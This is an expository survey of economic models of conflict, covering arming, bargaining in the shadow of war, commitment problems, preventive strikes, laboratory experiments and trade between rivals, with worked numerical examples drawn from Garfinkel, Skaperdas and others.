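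Suppose a group of farmers could keep 50 goods by protecting themselves. If a single lord uses 10 goods to protect them, they can produce 100. The lord can leave them with 50 and keep the remaining 40. If two lords fight over that 40 at m = 1, each uses 10 goods on the fight, according to the formula for a fixed prize. The fight uses up 20 goods in total, while the farmers still have 50.

This pessimistic result depends on lords competing by force. If farmers could easily move to whichever lord charged least, competition would push taxes down. Bös and Kolmar cite a 1995 model by Sutter in which competition between private defence agencies can secure people's rights. The disagreement is largely about whether clients can leave a protector who exploits them without being stopped by force.

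Even a single ruler's power to exploit has limits. In a 1997 model by Grossman, also summarised by Bös and Kolmar, people turn from production to predation if the ruler spends too little of the tax revenue on securing property. In the example, the lord could not leave the farmers with less than 50, because then they would do better on their own.

Subjects can sometimes impose stricter limits on rulers. Boyce and Bruner describe how William the Conqueror declared all the land in England his own, then took back estates he had granted and sold them to the highest bidder. In 1215, an army of nobles forced King John to accept the Magna Carta, which barred him from imposing taxes without a council's consent or seizing property without due process. Skaperdas treats later institutions, such as wider representation and checks and balances, as further restraints on rulers. He considers them highly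 imperfect but better than the usual alternative, autocratic and corrupt rule.

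## Bargaining backed by arms

King John's nobles used an army to obtain a charter. Armed rivals often bargain in this way and fight only as a last resort. A *settlement* is a division of the prize that the rivals agree on without fighting, while both keep their arms. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, the sides first choose their arms and then negotiate over the prize. Both must consent to a settlement, and if either refuses, they fight.

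Once both sides are armed, they usually have good reason to settle, most obviously because fighting destroys things. Let s be the *surviving share*, the fraction of the prize left after an open fight. In the production model with two equal sides, R = 100 and m = 1, each side arms with 50 and the pot is 100. If s = 0.5, a fight leaves 50 goods, so each side expects 25. Both would prefer any division of the 100 goods that gives each more than 25. They need no court to enforce it, because a side that received less could still fight.

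Even a fight that destroyed nothing would be risky, and a side that dislikes risk would accept less than its average winnings to avoid one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no formal proof, however, that disliking risk makes people readier to negotiate when the sides also disagree about the odds.

A winner-takes-all fight can also leave both sides with a poor mix of resources. Suppose output is the square root of the product of land and labour. Each side has 100 units of labour and 25 of undisputed land, and they contest 150 units of land. If one side wins it all, the winner produces 132 goods and the loser 50, an average of 91. If they split the contested land equally, each produces 100.

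### Arming in the expectation of a settlement

Sides that expect to settle still arm, because arms affect the terms of the settlement. If they agree to divide the pot in proportion to their chances of winning a fight, each arms as much as it would for war. This is because the destruction in a war reduces the gains and losses from arming by the same proportion, which leaves the best level of arming unchanged. With R = 100 and m = 1, each side still puts 50 into arms, but settling avoids the destruction, so each consumes 50 instead of 25.

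They could instead *split the surplus*, which means giving each side what it would expect from a fight and dividing equally the goods saved by not fighting. Side 1's share of the pot is then

$$s\,p_1 + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

Another unit of arms now raises side 1's share by only s times as much as before, but still takes one good out of the pot. For equal sides, the condition for the best level of arms becomes G = sm(R − G), which gives

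$$G = \frac{sm}{sm+1}R \quad\text{and consumption of}\quad \frac{R}{sm+1}\ \text{each}$$

At s = 0.5 and m = 1, each side puts 33 goods into arms and consumes 67. Neither side could safely disarm alone, because it would then get only a quarter of the pot, or 42 goods.

| Surviving share s | Consumption each: open fighting | Consumption each: division by winning chances | Consumption each: splitting the surplus | Arming each: splitting the surplus |
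|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 38 | 50 | 57 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 67 | 33 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 50 | 80 | 20 |

When the sides split the surplus, they arm less and consume more the more destructive war is, because fighting would bring even the stronger side little and so arms matter less to the bargain. This benefit depends on the talks succeeding. If both sides expected half of all talks to fail for unrelated reasons, each would expect 45 goods at s = 0.25, compared with 50 if fighting destroyed nothing.

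### Norms against threats

Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, compare three rules for dividing contested land. Under *split-the-surplus*, the division depends directly on what each side would get from a fight. Under *equal sacrifice*, both sides give up the same amount from the best outcome each could hope for, in which its rival gets only the rival's expected payoff from fighting. More arms then help a side only indirectly, by reducing the best outcome its rival could hope for. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* rule, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain over fighting, comes between the two.

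Anbarci and colleagues prove that when the sides are identical, splitting the surplus leads to the most arming and equal sacrifice to the least. The table applies their formulas to the earlier land example, with m = 1 and a war that destroys nothing. Each side can now use some of its 100 units of labour for arms.

| | Arming each | Output each |
|---|---|---|
| Open fighting | 31 | 76 on average |
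| Splitting the surplus | 30 | 84 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 27 | 85 |
| Equal sacrifice | 25 | 87 |

Anbarci and colleagues use this ranking to explain why governments that keep large armies also condemn threats. Condemning threats may help maintain a norm that threats should not decide disputes, and that norm makes arms less useful, though the condemnations can look hypocritical. In this example, though, avoiding a fight adds at least 8 goods to each side's output, while moving to the best of the three rules adds only 3 more.

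The ranking does not hold if the sides divide goods directly, as in the production model, because all three rules then give the same result. If the sides are very unequal, there may be no rule that is best for both. The model also assumes that both sides will follow the rule, so it does not explain why a side that gains from threats would give them up.

A norm of splitting the pot equally, however well armed each side is, would go further and remove any reason to arm for a better bargain. But the norm would hold only if neither side could gain by fighting instead. In the production model, two unarmed sides would split a pot of 200 and get 100 each. At s = 0.75, a side that armed alone could reject its 100, win the fight and keep about 150. If s is 0.5 or less, even a certain victory would bring no more than the equal share.

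*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, a 2018 paper by Michelle Garfinkel and Constantinos Syropoulos, adds trade to the comparison. If the gains from trade are large, either splitting the surplus or equal sacrifice can support peace with no arms. Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, always leads to some arming. In a forum post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor proposes gentler fallback positions for failed talks but treats the problem of finding a better rule as open.

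### Hidden strength and bluffing

Bargaining can fail if one side does not know how strong the other is. Suppose the pot is 100 and 80 percent of it would survive a fight (s = 0.8). Side 1 makes a single offer without knowing whether its rival is strong or weak. A strong rival would have a 75 percent chance of winning a fight and so would expect 60 from fighting, while a weak one would have a 25 percent chance and expect 20.

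If side 1 offers 60, a weak or a strong rival accepts and side 1 keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak rival accepts and side 1 keeps 80, but a strong one fights and side 1 expects only 20. The low offer is better on average if the chance that the rival is weak is above one third, so side 1 may risk a war that both sides know would be wasteful. Side 1 has reason to be more cautious when war is more destructive. At s = 0.5, the low offer is better only if the chance that the rival is weak is above two thirds.

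A strong rival cannot solve the problem by announcing its strength, because a weak rival could make the same claim and would gain 40 goods if side 1 believed it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe several models in which fighting conveys information that words cannot. Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator showed in 1985 that war can be a costly way of communicating. Fearon suggested that a state might fight to prove its strength to others it will bargain with later. In a model by Santiago Sánchez-Pagés, limited battles reveal strength while talks continue.

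Karl Wärneryd found that rivals can arm less heavily when only one of them knows the value of the prize than when both do.

### Offers made before strength is known

Fighting can also break out when neither side has any secrets. In Taylor's model, a government offers rebels a share of the country's resources before a random shock changes the rebels' strength. Both sides see the shock, and either can then fight, but they cannot renegotiate.

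An offer guarantees peace only if each side's share is at least as much as it could expect from a fight after the shock most favourable to it. Suppose the two sides are equally armed before the shock, total resources are 100 and s = 0.7. If the shock can raise either side's chance of winning to 60 percent at most, each needs at least 42, so any division that gives both sides that much is safe. If it can raise the chance to 75 percent, each needs at least 52.5, which is more than half, so no division is safe. When s is 0.5 or less, an equal division is always safe, because even a side certain to win would gain nothing by fighting.

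The government may not make a safe offer even if one exists. The next table applies Taylor's formulas to a government with an 88 percent chance of winning before the shock, again with s = 0.7. All shocks in the possible range are equally likely.

| Rebels' chance of winning after the shock | Smallest offer that guarantees peace | Government's best offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–18% | 13 | 13 | 0% |
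| 5–27% | 19 | 19 | 0% |
| 3–38% | 26 | 17 | 22% |
| 2–43% | 30 | 16 | 28% |

A little uncertainty helps the rebels, because the government offers more to be sure of peace. With greater uncertainty, the offer needed to guarantee peace becomes so large that the government prefers to offer less and hope the rebels turn out weak. Taylor concludes that monitoring and arms inspections can help keep the peace, but only where uncertainty is high enough for the government to risk war. Weak groups may resist inspection, since uncertainty can get them better offers. Renegotiation after the shock would also help, because both sides would then know the odds and fighting would still destroy 30 percent of the resources.

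### When the richer or stronger side prefers war

In the two-stage model, the sides first choose their arms and then choose between war and settlement. Once they have armed, both do better by settling. In *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018) reverse the order, so that each side can commit to war before either arms. The richer side may then prefer war because its rival will arm less.

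If two sides have resources of 150 and 50, m = 1, and they agree to divide their combined goods in proportion to their chances of winning, each arms with 50 and consumes 50. If they instead fight a war that destroys 10 percent of the winner's goods and 55 percent of the loser's, the poorer side arms with only 37, because it is fighting mainly for its rival's goods and many of those would not survive. The richer side arms with 48, has a 57 percent chance of winning and expects 56 goods, while the poorer side expects 25. Together they expect 19 fewer goods than under the agreement, but the richer side expects 6 more.

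To get this advantage, the richer side must rule out a settlement before arming starts. Garfinkel and Syropoulos suggest that it could refuse to negotiate, or put a hawk in charge of foreign policy. The advantage also depends on how the sides would divide the goods in peace. In this example, if they split the surplus, each arms with 36. The richer side then consumes 76 and the poorer 53, so both prefer peace.

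Where the richer side prefers war, the poorer side may be able to secure peace by first handing over some of its resources. If it gives up about 8 of its 50 units, it has only 42 left to spend on arms in peacetime. War would then reduce its arming by much less than it would have without the transfer, and the richer side does slightly better by settling. The poorer side still consumes about 50, twice what it expected from war. The transfer works even though it makes the sides more unequal and does not bind the richer side to peace.

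Such transfers can fail to prevent war when much of each side's output is secure. The poorer side then has less to lose in a war, and it could have kept most of what the resources it hands over would have produced. For some divisions of resources, the necessary transfer leaves it worse off than war would. Better protection of property can therefore make it harder to keep the peace through transfers. In other models, including one by Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón, the poorer side is the one tempted by war, so any transfer goes from rich to poor.

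A side can still prefer war even when the two sides would split the surplus from settling. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas 2019) models a dispute in which each side invests in advance, for example in weapons or lawyers, and pays further costs only if it fights. Suppose the prize is 100, a side's strength rises with the square root of its investment, and one side would win 75 percent of fights if both made equal efforts. If they expect to settle, each invests 9. The stronger side receives 75 and nets 66, while the weaker receives 25 and nets 16.

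If both sides are committed to fighting, the weaker side invests only 1, because it must also put resources into the fight and will probably lose. The stronger side invests 8, and each side puts another 9 into the fight. The stronger side wins 90 percent of the time and nets 73 on average, while the weaker side nets almost nothing. If the stronger side's advantage were smaller, so that it won two thirds of fights when both sides made equal efforts, it would net 56 from settling and 51 from fighting.

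Schaller and Skaperdas conclude that a balance of strength favours peace. But in Taylor's model, a safe division can withstand more uncertainty when the sides are unequal, because the weaker side has little hope of winning even after a lucky shock. The conclusions differ partly because Taylor holds each side's planned arms fixed, whereas Schaller and Skaperdas let the weaker side give up investing.

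Schaller and Skaperdas summarise laboratory results on unequal strength, which are mixed. In 2013, Sieberg and colleagues found more conflict than theory predicted, but inequality between the players did not increase it. In a 2014 experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues, inequality increased conflict, though by less than predicted. Herbst and colleagues found in 2017 that inequality led to conflict when the players bargained over the division themselves, but not when the experimenters set it. None of these experiments tested the effect of investing in advance.

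## Repeated dealings and shifts in power

The rivals in these bargains dealt with each other only once. If they expect to meet again, each must consider how its actions now will affect later dealings. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that people cooperate more when the "shadow of the future" is longer, meaning that later dealings matter more to them. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) recounts one of his examples, the cooperation that developed between opposing First World War units that faced each other across the trenches for long periods.

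In the contest for a prize of 200, as before, each side nets 100 per period if neither arms, 50 if both arm as the one-period model predicts, and 199 if it brings one unit of arms and the other side brings none. If they agree to stay unarmed and, as in Muthoo's model, any breach ends the agreement for good, cheating gains 99 once and loses 50 in each later period. The later losses are worth 50δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor, so neither side gains by cheating if δ is at least 0.66. Consistent with this reasoning, subjects in a 2005 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the game was more likely to continue.

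The argument depends on the same players returning, since a raider who is only passing through need not fear punishment. It also depends on today's act leaving everyone's strength unchanged, because a victim must be able to rearm to punish the cheat. If the side with one unit of arms could instead remove its unarmed rival for good, it would net 199 in the first period and about 200 in every later one, compared with 100 per period under the agreement. Cheating would roughly double its payoff at any δ, so even a patient player would cheat. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) likewise argues that the threat of future punishment cannot support disarmament if the loser of a fight will not be there to punish anyone.

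### When a fight removes the rival

Garfinkel and Skaperdas study conflict in a two-period model. In each period, two equal sides arm and then either settle or fight over a prize of 2R. If they settle, they split the surplus. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the surviving share s of the prize and the loser drops out. The winner then takes the second period's prize without arming, but the war also reduces that prize to a fraction s of its value. The sides cannot make binding agreements about future arms.

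To solve the model, start with the second period. There is no later period to think about, so the sides settle. Each arms with smR/2 and nets R(1 − sm/2). Now go back to the first period, when both sides have armed equally and must choose between settling and fighting. Their arms have cost the same either way. Settling gives each side R now and the second-period payoff later, while fighting gives each an even chance of 2sR in both periods. Both prefer to fight if

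$$sR(1+\delta) > R + \delta R\left(1 - \frac{sm}{2}\right) \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{1+\delta}{1+\delta+\delta m/2}$$

With R = 100, m = 1 and s = 0.9, settling in the first period gives each side 100, and fighting gives an average of 90. In the second period, a side that settled earlier spends 45 on arms and nets 55, whereas a side that fought has an even chance of 180, an average of 90. A side that fights therefore loses 10 now and gains 35 later, so fighting is the better choice if δ is above about 0.29. The 35 comes from saving 45 on arms and losing another 10 to the lasting damage. Fighting does not increase a side's average share of the prize, because each side is equally likely to win or lose everything.

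The table shows how destructive war can be before the sides prefer to settle.

| Discount factor δ | m = 0.5: war pays if it destroys less than | m = 1: war pays if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 11% | 20% |

Patience makes war more attractive here because the losses from fighting come early and much of the benefit comes late. Higher decisiveness also makes war more attractive, since the sides would then have to spend more on arms if they settled.

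Both sides would nevertheless be better off if they could rule out fighting in advance. At δ = 1 and s = 0.9, sides that expect to fight each arm with 90 in the first period, because winning then brings two prizes. Each wins 180 on average over the two periods and nets 90. If they could bind themselves to settle in both periods, each would arm with 45 per period and net 110 in total. But once they have armed, each prefers to fight, so they would not keep an unenforced promise to settle.

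The case for war is stronger when the two sides deal with each other for longer. In an example by Skaperdas, each side spends 20 on arms per period, and a war destroys 20 of that period's prize of 100 but leaves later prizes intact. By fighting, each side loses an average of 10 in the first period and saves 20 in the second, so war is better than peace if the discount factor δ is above 0.5. If the saving recurred in every later period forever, war would be better at any δ above one third.

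### How a longer future raises arming

These examples took the level of arms as given to compare war with settlement, but the future also affects how much the sides arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a 1993 paper by Robert Powell and a 1996 paper by Skaperdas and Syropoulos, which found in different settings that placing more weight on the future can increase the incentive to arm. In neither paper could the sides negotiate a settlement.

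McBride and Skaperdas do allow for settlement, in a model where dealings can continue indefinitely. The sides contest a prize of Y in each period. The winner of a fight gets sY in the period of the fight and the whole of Y in every later period. The total stake is therefore the discounted value of all these prizes, and each side arms with a fraction m/4 of it:

$$G = \frac{m}{4}\left(s + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)Y$$

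With Y = 100, m = 1 and s = 0.5, each side spends 12.5 on arms if there is no future, 19 at δ = 0.2 and 29 at δ = 0.4. Sides that expect to settle arm just as heavily, but they must buy arms again every period, whereas after a fight neither side has to. When δ is above about 0.44, this repeated spending costs more than a war that destroys half of one period's prize.

Players in this model respond only to their present situation, so they cannot reach the kind of understanding Axelrod had in mind, in which they agree to hold fewer arms and threaten to rearm if someone breaks the agreement. Such a threat might keep arms somewhat lower, but it cannot deter an attack that eliminates the only party able to carry out the threat. The gain from such an attack also grows with δ.

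### Striking before power shifts

The two sides were equally strong in these models, and fighting was worthwhile because it ended the need for arms. A side that expects to grow weaker can have a reason to attack even if arms cost nothing. The standard model of this preventive attack comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Tingley sets out the derivation.

Two sides share a flow of goods worth 1 per period. If they fight, the winner takes the whole flow in every period from then on. Fighting would cost the declining side c, and it would win with probability p in the current period or p − Δ in any later one. In each period the rising side proposes a division, and the declining side either accepts it or fights.

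Fighting now is worth p/(1 − δ) − c to the declining side. After the shift, fighting will be worth only (p − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c, and the rising side will offer just enough to match this. To prevent an attack now, the rising side can give up at most the whole of today's flow, which is 1. The declining side therefore attacks if

$$\frac{p}{1-\delta} - c > 1 + \delta\left(\frac{p-\Delta}{1-\delta} - c\right)$$

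which simplifies to

$$\frac{\delta\Delta}{1-\delta} > 1 - p + c(1-\delta)$$

The left side is the discounted loss from a smaller chance of winning. The right side is the largest possible gain from waiting one period, which comes from receiving the whole flow for that period instead of an average of p, and from putting off the cost of war.

At δ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 1, the declining side attacks if Δ is above about 0.056. Suppose Δ is 0.1. The whole flow is worth 10 today, so fighting now is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If the declining side waits, it can get at most 1 now and the equivalent of 4 from the next period on, which together are worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 today. It therefore attacks, even though waiting would lower its chance of winning only from 60 to 50 percent.

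If war also costs the rising side 1, that side expects 3 from it, so fighting reduces the total from 10 to 8. Both sides would prefer to war a split that gives the declining side 0.55 of the flow in every period, worth 5.5 to it and 4.5 to its rival. But after the shift, the rising side could offer 0.4 per period without provoking a war, and it has no reason to offer more, so its promise of 0.55 is not credible. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a side cannot bind itself today to what it will do once it is stronger.

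As the future gains weight, a smaller shift in power is enough to make the declining side attack. With the same p and c, the smallest shift that leads to an attack is 0.30 at δ = 0.7, 0.15 at δ = 0.8 and 0.024 at δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.5, no shift is large enough, because Δ would have to exceed 0.9 and the side's chance of winning is only 0.6 to begin with. This pattern arises partly because c stays at 1 while the flow becomes more valuable, but the threshold still falls as δ rises if war always costs a tenth of the flow's total value.

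The model assumes that both sides foresee the shift, that it is permanent, and that a single war settles the dispute for good. It also assumes that the rising side can pay no more than one period's flow at a time. McBride and Skaperdas regard this limit on transfers as the ultimate reason for war in Fearon's model. In the example with Δ = 0.1, an immediate payment of 1.4 would prevent the attack. The rising side could try to borrow the extra 0.4 against its larger future share, but under anarchy no court could force it to repay.

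An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem even if neither side is growing stronger. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe Powell's 2006 argument that a side which holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent, and so faces the equivalent of a large, rapid shift in power. Suppose two equal sides share a flow worth 10, whoever strikes first wins 60 percent of the time, and war costs each side 0.5. Each expects 5.5 from striking first, so a peaceful division would have to provide 11 in total, more than the 10 available. If war cost each side 1, an equal division would be just enough.

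The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states that expect a rival to develop artificial superintelligence.

Historical wars provide only weak evidence about these models. McBride and Skaperdas note that civil wars since the Second World War have lasted more than seven years on average. By then, each side should know a good deal about the other's strength, so hidden information is not a very convincing explanation for continued fighting. The hope of lasting dominance could explain it better, but researchers cannot tell from a war's length how much its leaders care about the future. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that such hopes prolonged the First World War after it reached a stalemate, while Stephen Van Evera, whom Tingley cites, argued that short-term concerns about shifting power had undermined cooperation in 1914. Tingley ran laboratory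 experiments partly because researchers have found leaders' time horizons so hard to measure.

### The length of the future in the laboratory

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two subjects competed for 100 points per round, and each spent a fixed 30 points on arms. They could "split" the prize or "flip" for it. The instructions did not mention war. If both chose to split, each netted 20 points in every round. If either chose to flip, a random draw picked a winner, and the fight destroyed 30 points. The winner netted 40 points in that round and the loser lost 30. In any later round, the winner received the full 100 points without spending any on arms, and the loser received nothing.

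The subjects chose once per match, knowing the chance that each round would lead to another. This chance represents δ. According to the model, fighting is worthwhile on average if the chance is above one third.

| Chance of another round | Average payoff from settling | Average payoff from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
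| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The large increase in fighting when the chance of another round was 0.5 rather than 0 supports the prediction. It appeared in all three sessions, whether that chance rose or fell during the session. The overall difference in fighting between 0.5 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, although fighting became much more profitable. Risk aversion may have kept some subjects from fighting, since a loser ended the match 30 points down however long the match lasted.

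Even with no future rounds, about half the pairs fought, although subjects chose to fight only 27 percent of the time. Peace required both subjects to agree, so either one could force a fight.

Individual subjects were less consistent than the averages. Of the 72 subjects, 39 chose to fight more often at both 0.5 and 0.75 than at 0. Of the 52 who later said a longer expected match had made them more likely to fight, and explained why, 35 showed this pattern, compared with 4 of the other 20. McBride and Skaperdas take this as evidence that understanding the situation led people to fight. But they asked the question after subjects had made their choices, so some answers may only describe what subjects remembered doing.

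The experiment tests only part of the theory, because subjects could not choose their arms or negotiate, and a decision to split lasted for the whole match. It shows that many people will risk a fight when a longer future makes fighting more profitable, but not that they would work out for themselves that a longer future has this effect.

Tingley tested the preventive strike with 36 subjects in each of two conditions. One subject offered a division of a resource worth 1 point per round, and a second subject accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, each lost 0.2 points and a lottery decided who took the resource for the rest of the match. The second subject had a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only a 30 percent chance in later rounds. The chance of another round was 0.3 in one condition and 0.7 in the other.

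In the notation used above, p is 0.7, Δ is 0.4 and c is 0.2. With a 0.7 chance of another round, the left side of the attack condition is 0.93 and the right side is 0.36, so the responder should reject any first offer. With a 0.3 chance, the left side is 0.17 and the right side is 0.44, so the proposer should offer 0.73 and the responder should accept.

The subjects played through the experiment twice. The first time, responders rejected 54 percent of first offers when the future was long and 55 percent when it was short. The second time, they rejected 63 percent when it was long and 51 percent when it was short, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test).

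Low offers hid much of the effect. When the future was short, proposers offered an average of 0.56 in the first run and 0.63 in the second. A responder who followed the theory would have rejected such offers, even though a higher one could have prevented a fight. Among offers of 0.7 or more, responders in the second run rejected 61 percent when the future was long and 35 percent when it was short. This difference is much clearer, but both rates are far from the predicted 100 percent and nearly zero, respectively.

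The larger differences in the second run suggest that subjects learned how the game worked. In a follow-up with the long future, students who had attended a lecture on repeated games rejected first offers somewhat more often than students who had not yet attended it, although the difference could easily have been due to chance. The lecture had covered cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so these students do not seem to have assumed that a longer future always favours cooperation.

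The experiments support two reasons for fighting. Subjects in the first could avoid paying for arms later by fighting, while those in the second had no arms to pay for but stood to lose bargaining strength. Both experiments made victory permanent, which may be the least realistic part of the theory.

### Limited defeats, outside enforcement and slower shifts

A defeated side often survives and rearms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say their result does not require the loser to be eliminated, as long as defeat leaves it with few enough resources compared with the winner. McBride and Skaperdas report that the result also holds for a series of small battles in which a side drops out only after losing several.

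But whether fighting is better than settling depends heavily on the size of the winner's lasting advantage. In the earlier two-period example with s = 0.9, fighting was better if δ was above 0.29. Suppose instead that the loser stays in the contest but would then win only 10 percent of fights when equally armed. Each side still spends about 15 on arms in the second period, and fighting in the first period is better only if δ is above 0.49. If the loser would win 25 percent of such fights, each side spends about 30, and both sides do better to settle at any δ, however patient they are.

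Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that existing versions of the theory do not explain how fighting could solve the commitment problem, and so end the war, without destroying one side. A loser that survives may grow strong again, which gives the winner reason to fear the next shift in power.

The amount of destruction may depend on arms. Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Costs of Conflict*, argue that this assumption is more reasonable than a fixed loss and makes cooperation more likely. They tested both assumptions in an experiment that builds on the one by McBride and Skaperdas. If destruction does increase with arms, a longer future that leads both sides to arm more heavily would also make war more destructive, which would offset some of the incentive to fight.

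An outside enforcer could remove that incentive without abolishing arms. In the two-period example at δ = 1, a binding limit of 20 units each in the second period would be enough. Each side would then net 80 after settling, so by fighting it would gain only 10 more in the second period, no more than it would lose in the first. McBride and Skaperdas think that courts, checks and balances or other third parties may be necessary to enforce long-term agreements. These are expensive and slow to build, but people who value the future highly have more reason to invest in them. Patience can therefore still favour peace if there is time to build institutions before a fight breaks out. The enforcer must also be strong enough to restrain both sides without exploiting them, a problem that arose earlier with lords and kings.

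Inspection helps in these models mainly by giving a side time to respond, because both sides already know how strong the other is and what is about to change. In the first example, an unarmed side lost everything because its rival armed without warning. If inspectors had reported the breach early enough for that side to arm too, the rival would have faced an even fight. Early warning can also backfire, since a side that learns its rival is rearming may attack before the rival has finished.

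Slowing the shift in power can keep the peace without an enforcer. In the preventive-strike example with δ = 0.9 and c = 1, suppose the declining side's chance of winning will fall from 60 to 40 percent. If it falls all at once, the declining side attacks. If it falls in four steps of 5 points, one per period, that side never attacks, because the smallest drop that would provoke an attack is 5.6 points at the start and rises as the side weakens. At each step, the rising side can offer enough of the current flow to make waiting worthwhile, though the declining side still ends up with a smaller share.

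The sides might keep the steps small by agreeing to transfer territory or other sources of strength gradually. Tingley cites a 2009 result by Thomas Chadefaux that bargaining over the distribution of power itself can eliminate the commitment problem. For example, a side that is growing too fast could hand over some of the land that supports its army. This works only if the sides can divide and transfer whatever makes them strong, which is easier with land than with a growing population or a new weapon. A transfer that is too large would itself be a sudden shift in power.

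## Trade between potential rivals

Potential rivals can often gain by trading, and they have a reason to avoid war if they could lose that trade. But goods on their way to market are easier to steal than goods at home, and access to a market can make a disputed resource more valuable and so increase the fighting over it.

### Safe goods at home, insecure goods for exchange

Garfinkel and Skaperdas extend the production model with two equal sides by adding a safe alternative to joint production. Joint production yields one good per unit of resources, but it needs both sides, and they divide the output according to their arms. A side can instead use resources on its own, which yields only γ goods per unit, where γ is less than 1, but nobody can take these goods. A side that lives entirely from them is in autarky.

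In autarky neither side needs arms, so each consumes γR. If they exchange, each arms as in the production model and consumes R/(m + 1). Armed exchange is therefore possible only if

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{m+1}$$

With R = 100 and decisiveness m = 1, armed exchange gives each side 50 goods, as before. If γ = 0.6, autarky is better because it gives each side 60 goods. If γ = 0.4, autarky gives each side 40 goods, so exchange is better, but only while decisiveness is low. If m rises to 2, exchange gives each side only 33 goods, less than under autarky.

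This condition assumes that a side either takes part fully or stays out. If a side could instead contribute a token amount to joint production, use most of its resources at home and still claim part of the pot by force, armed exchange at m = 1 would break down once γ rose above 0.44 instead of 0.5. At γ = 0.44, a side could put 25 units into arms and 75 into home production and get 17 goods from the pot and 33 from home, as much as it gets by taking part fully.

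Autarky remains an equilibrium even when exchange would be better for both sides. If one side stays at home, there is no joint output, so the other gains nothing by preparing for exchange. At γ = 0.4 and m = 1, a side that stays at home is guaranteed 40 goods. A side that arms and prepares for exchange gets 50 if the other does the same and nothing if it does not. A side should therefore take part only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the other will too.

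Economists often explain a lack of trade by the fear that a partner will not pay or deliver. In this model, both sides can protect themselves against cheating, but the protection may cost more than the trade is worth. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that long-distance traders were often hard to tell from warriors. The Vikings, the Venetians and the English and Dutch East India companies, for example, all traded and fought.

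*Trade and Security, I* (Anderson and Marcouiller 1997) models people who choose between careers in production and predation. The model has three kinds of equilibrium. In autarky, there is neither predation nor defence. In insecure exchange, there is some of both, and in secure exchange, defence deters all predators. Trade occurs only within a narrow range of values for the effectiveness of attack and defence, and it is secure in two thirds of those cases. In the version published in 2005 as *Anarchy and Autarky*, most values again lead to autarky when people have no institutions for sharing risk or coordinating their defence.

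Better security can hurt some producers because it changes the prices at which countries trade. Suppose a large country exports 100 bales, pirates take 20, and the other 80 sell for 1.5 each, for a total of 120. If all 100 arrive and the price falls to 1.1, the country earns only 110. Anderson and Marcouiller find losses of this kind among producers in large, poor countries.

Real trade often continues despite heavy losses. In a 2006 paper, James Anderson repeats a report in *The Economist* about a beer truck in Cameroon that lost a third of its load to extortion at 47 roadblocks along 313 miles. He also cites his earlier estimate with Marcouiller that insecurity reduces Latin American countries' trade as much as their protectionist policies do.

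### Rivals who sell what they fight over

In other disputes, the goods are safe in transit but the rivals contest the resource behind them, such as an oilfield. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2001), in *Guns, Butter, and Openness*, model two small countries that dispute oil-bearing land. Neither is large enough to affect world prices. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a simplified version with three stages:

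1. Each side divides its labour, R, between arms and other uses.
2. The sides divide the contested land, T, in proportion to their arms (m = 1).
3. Each side produces goods from its land and remaining labour. If it has access to the world market, it can first exchange one for the other at a fixed price.

Output is (land)^α × (labour)^(1−α), where α measures the importance of land. Let π be the world price of a unit of land, measured in labour. Under trade, another unit of arms costs side 1 one unit of labour and brings in land worth πT·G₂/(G₁ + G₂)². When the sides are equal, the gain matches the cost at

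$$G = \frac{\pi T}{4}$$

This is the earlier contest for a fixed prize, with a prize worth πT. If the price of land doubles, so does arming.

In autarky, a side cannot sell extra land and has to work it with its own labour. The more labour it has moved into arms, the less useful the land is to it. Each side then arms with αR/(2 − α), however much land is at stake.

Suppose α is 1/4, there is one unit of contested land, and each side has one unit of labour. In autarky, each side puts 14 percent of its labour into arms and consumes 0.749 goods. The table shows what happens when both can trade.

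| World price of land | Labour spent on arms | Consumption each | Consumption each if arming had stayed at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.856 | 0.792 |
| 0.571 | 14% | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.712 | 0.773 |
| 1.33 | 33% | 0.707 | 0.808 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.719 | 0.890 |
| 2.80 | 70% | 0.749 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.806 | 1.151 |

Without trade, the price of land would be 0.571. If the world price is lower, trade helps in two ways, because the sides can buy land cheaply and have less reason to fight over it. If the world price is between 0.571 and about 2.80, trade makes both sides worse off than they would be without it. Their consumption is lowest, at 0.707, when the price is 1.33. Above about 2.80, land sells for so much that trade makes both sides better off despite the extra arming. At a price of 4, the sides put all their labour into arms and live by selling land, so arming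 cannot rise further.

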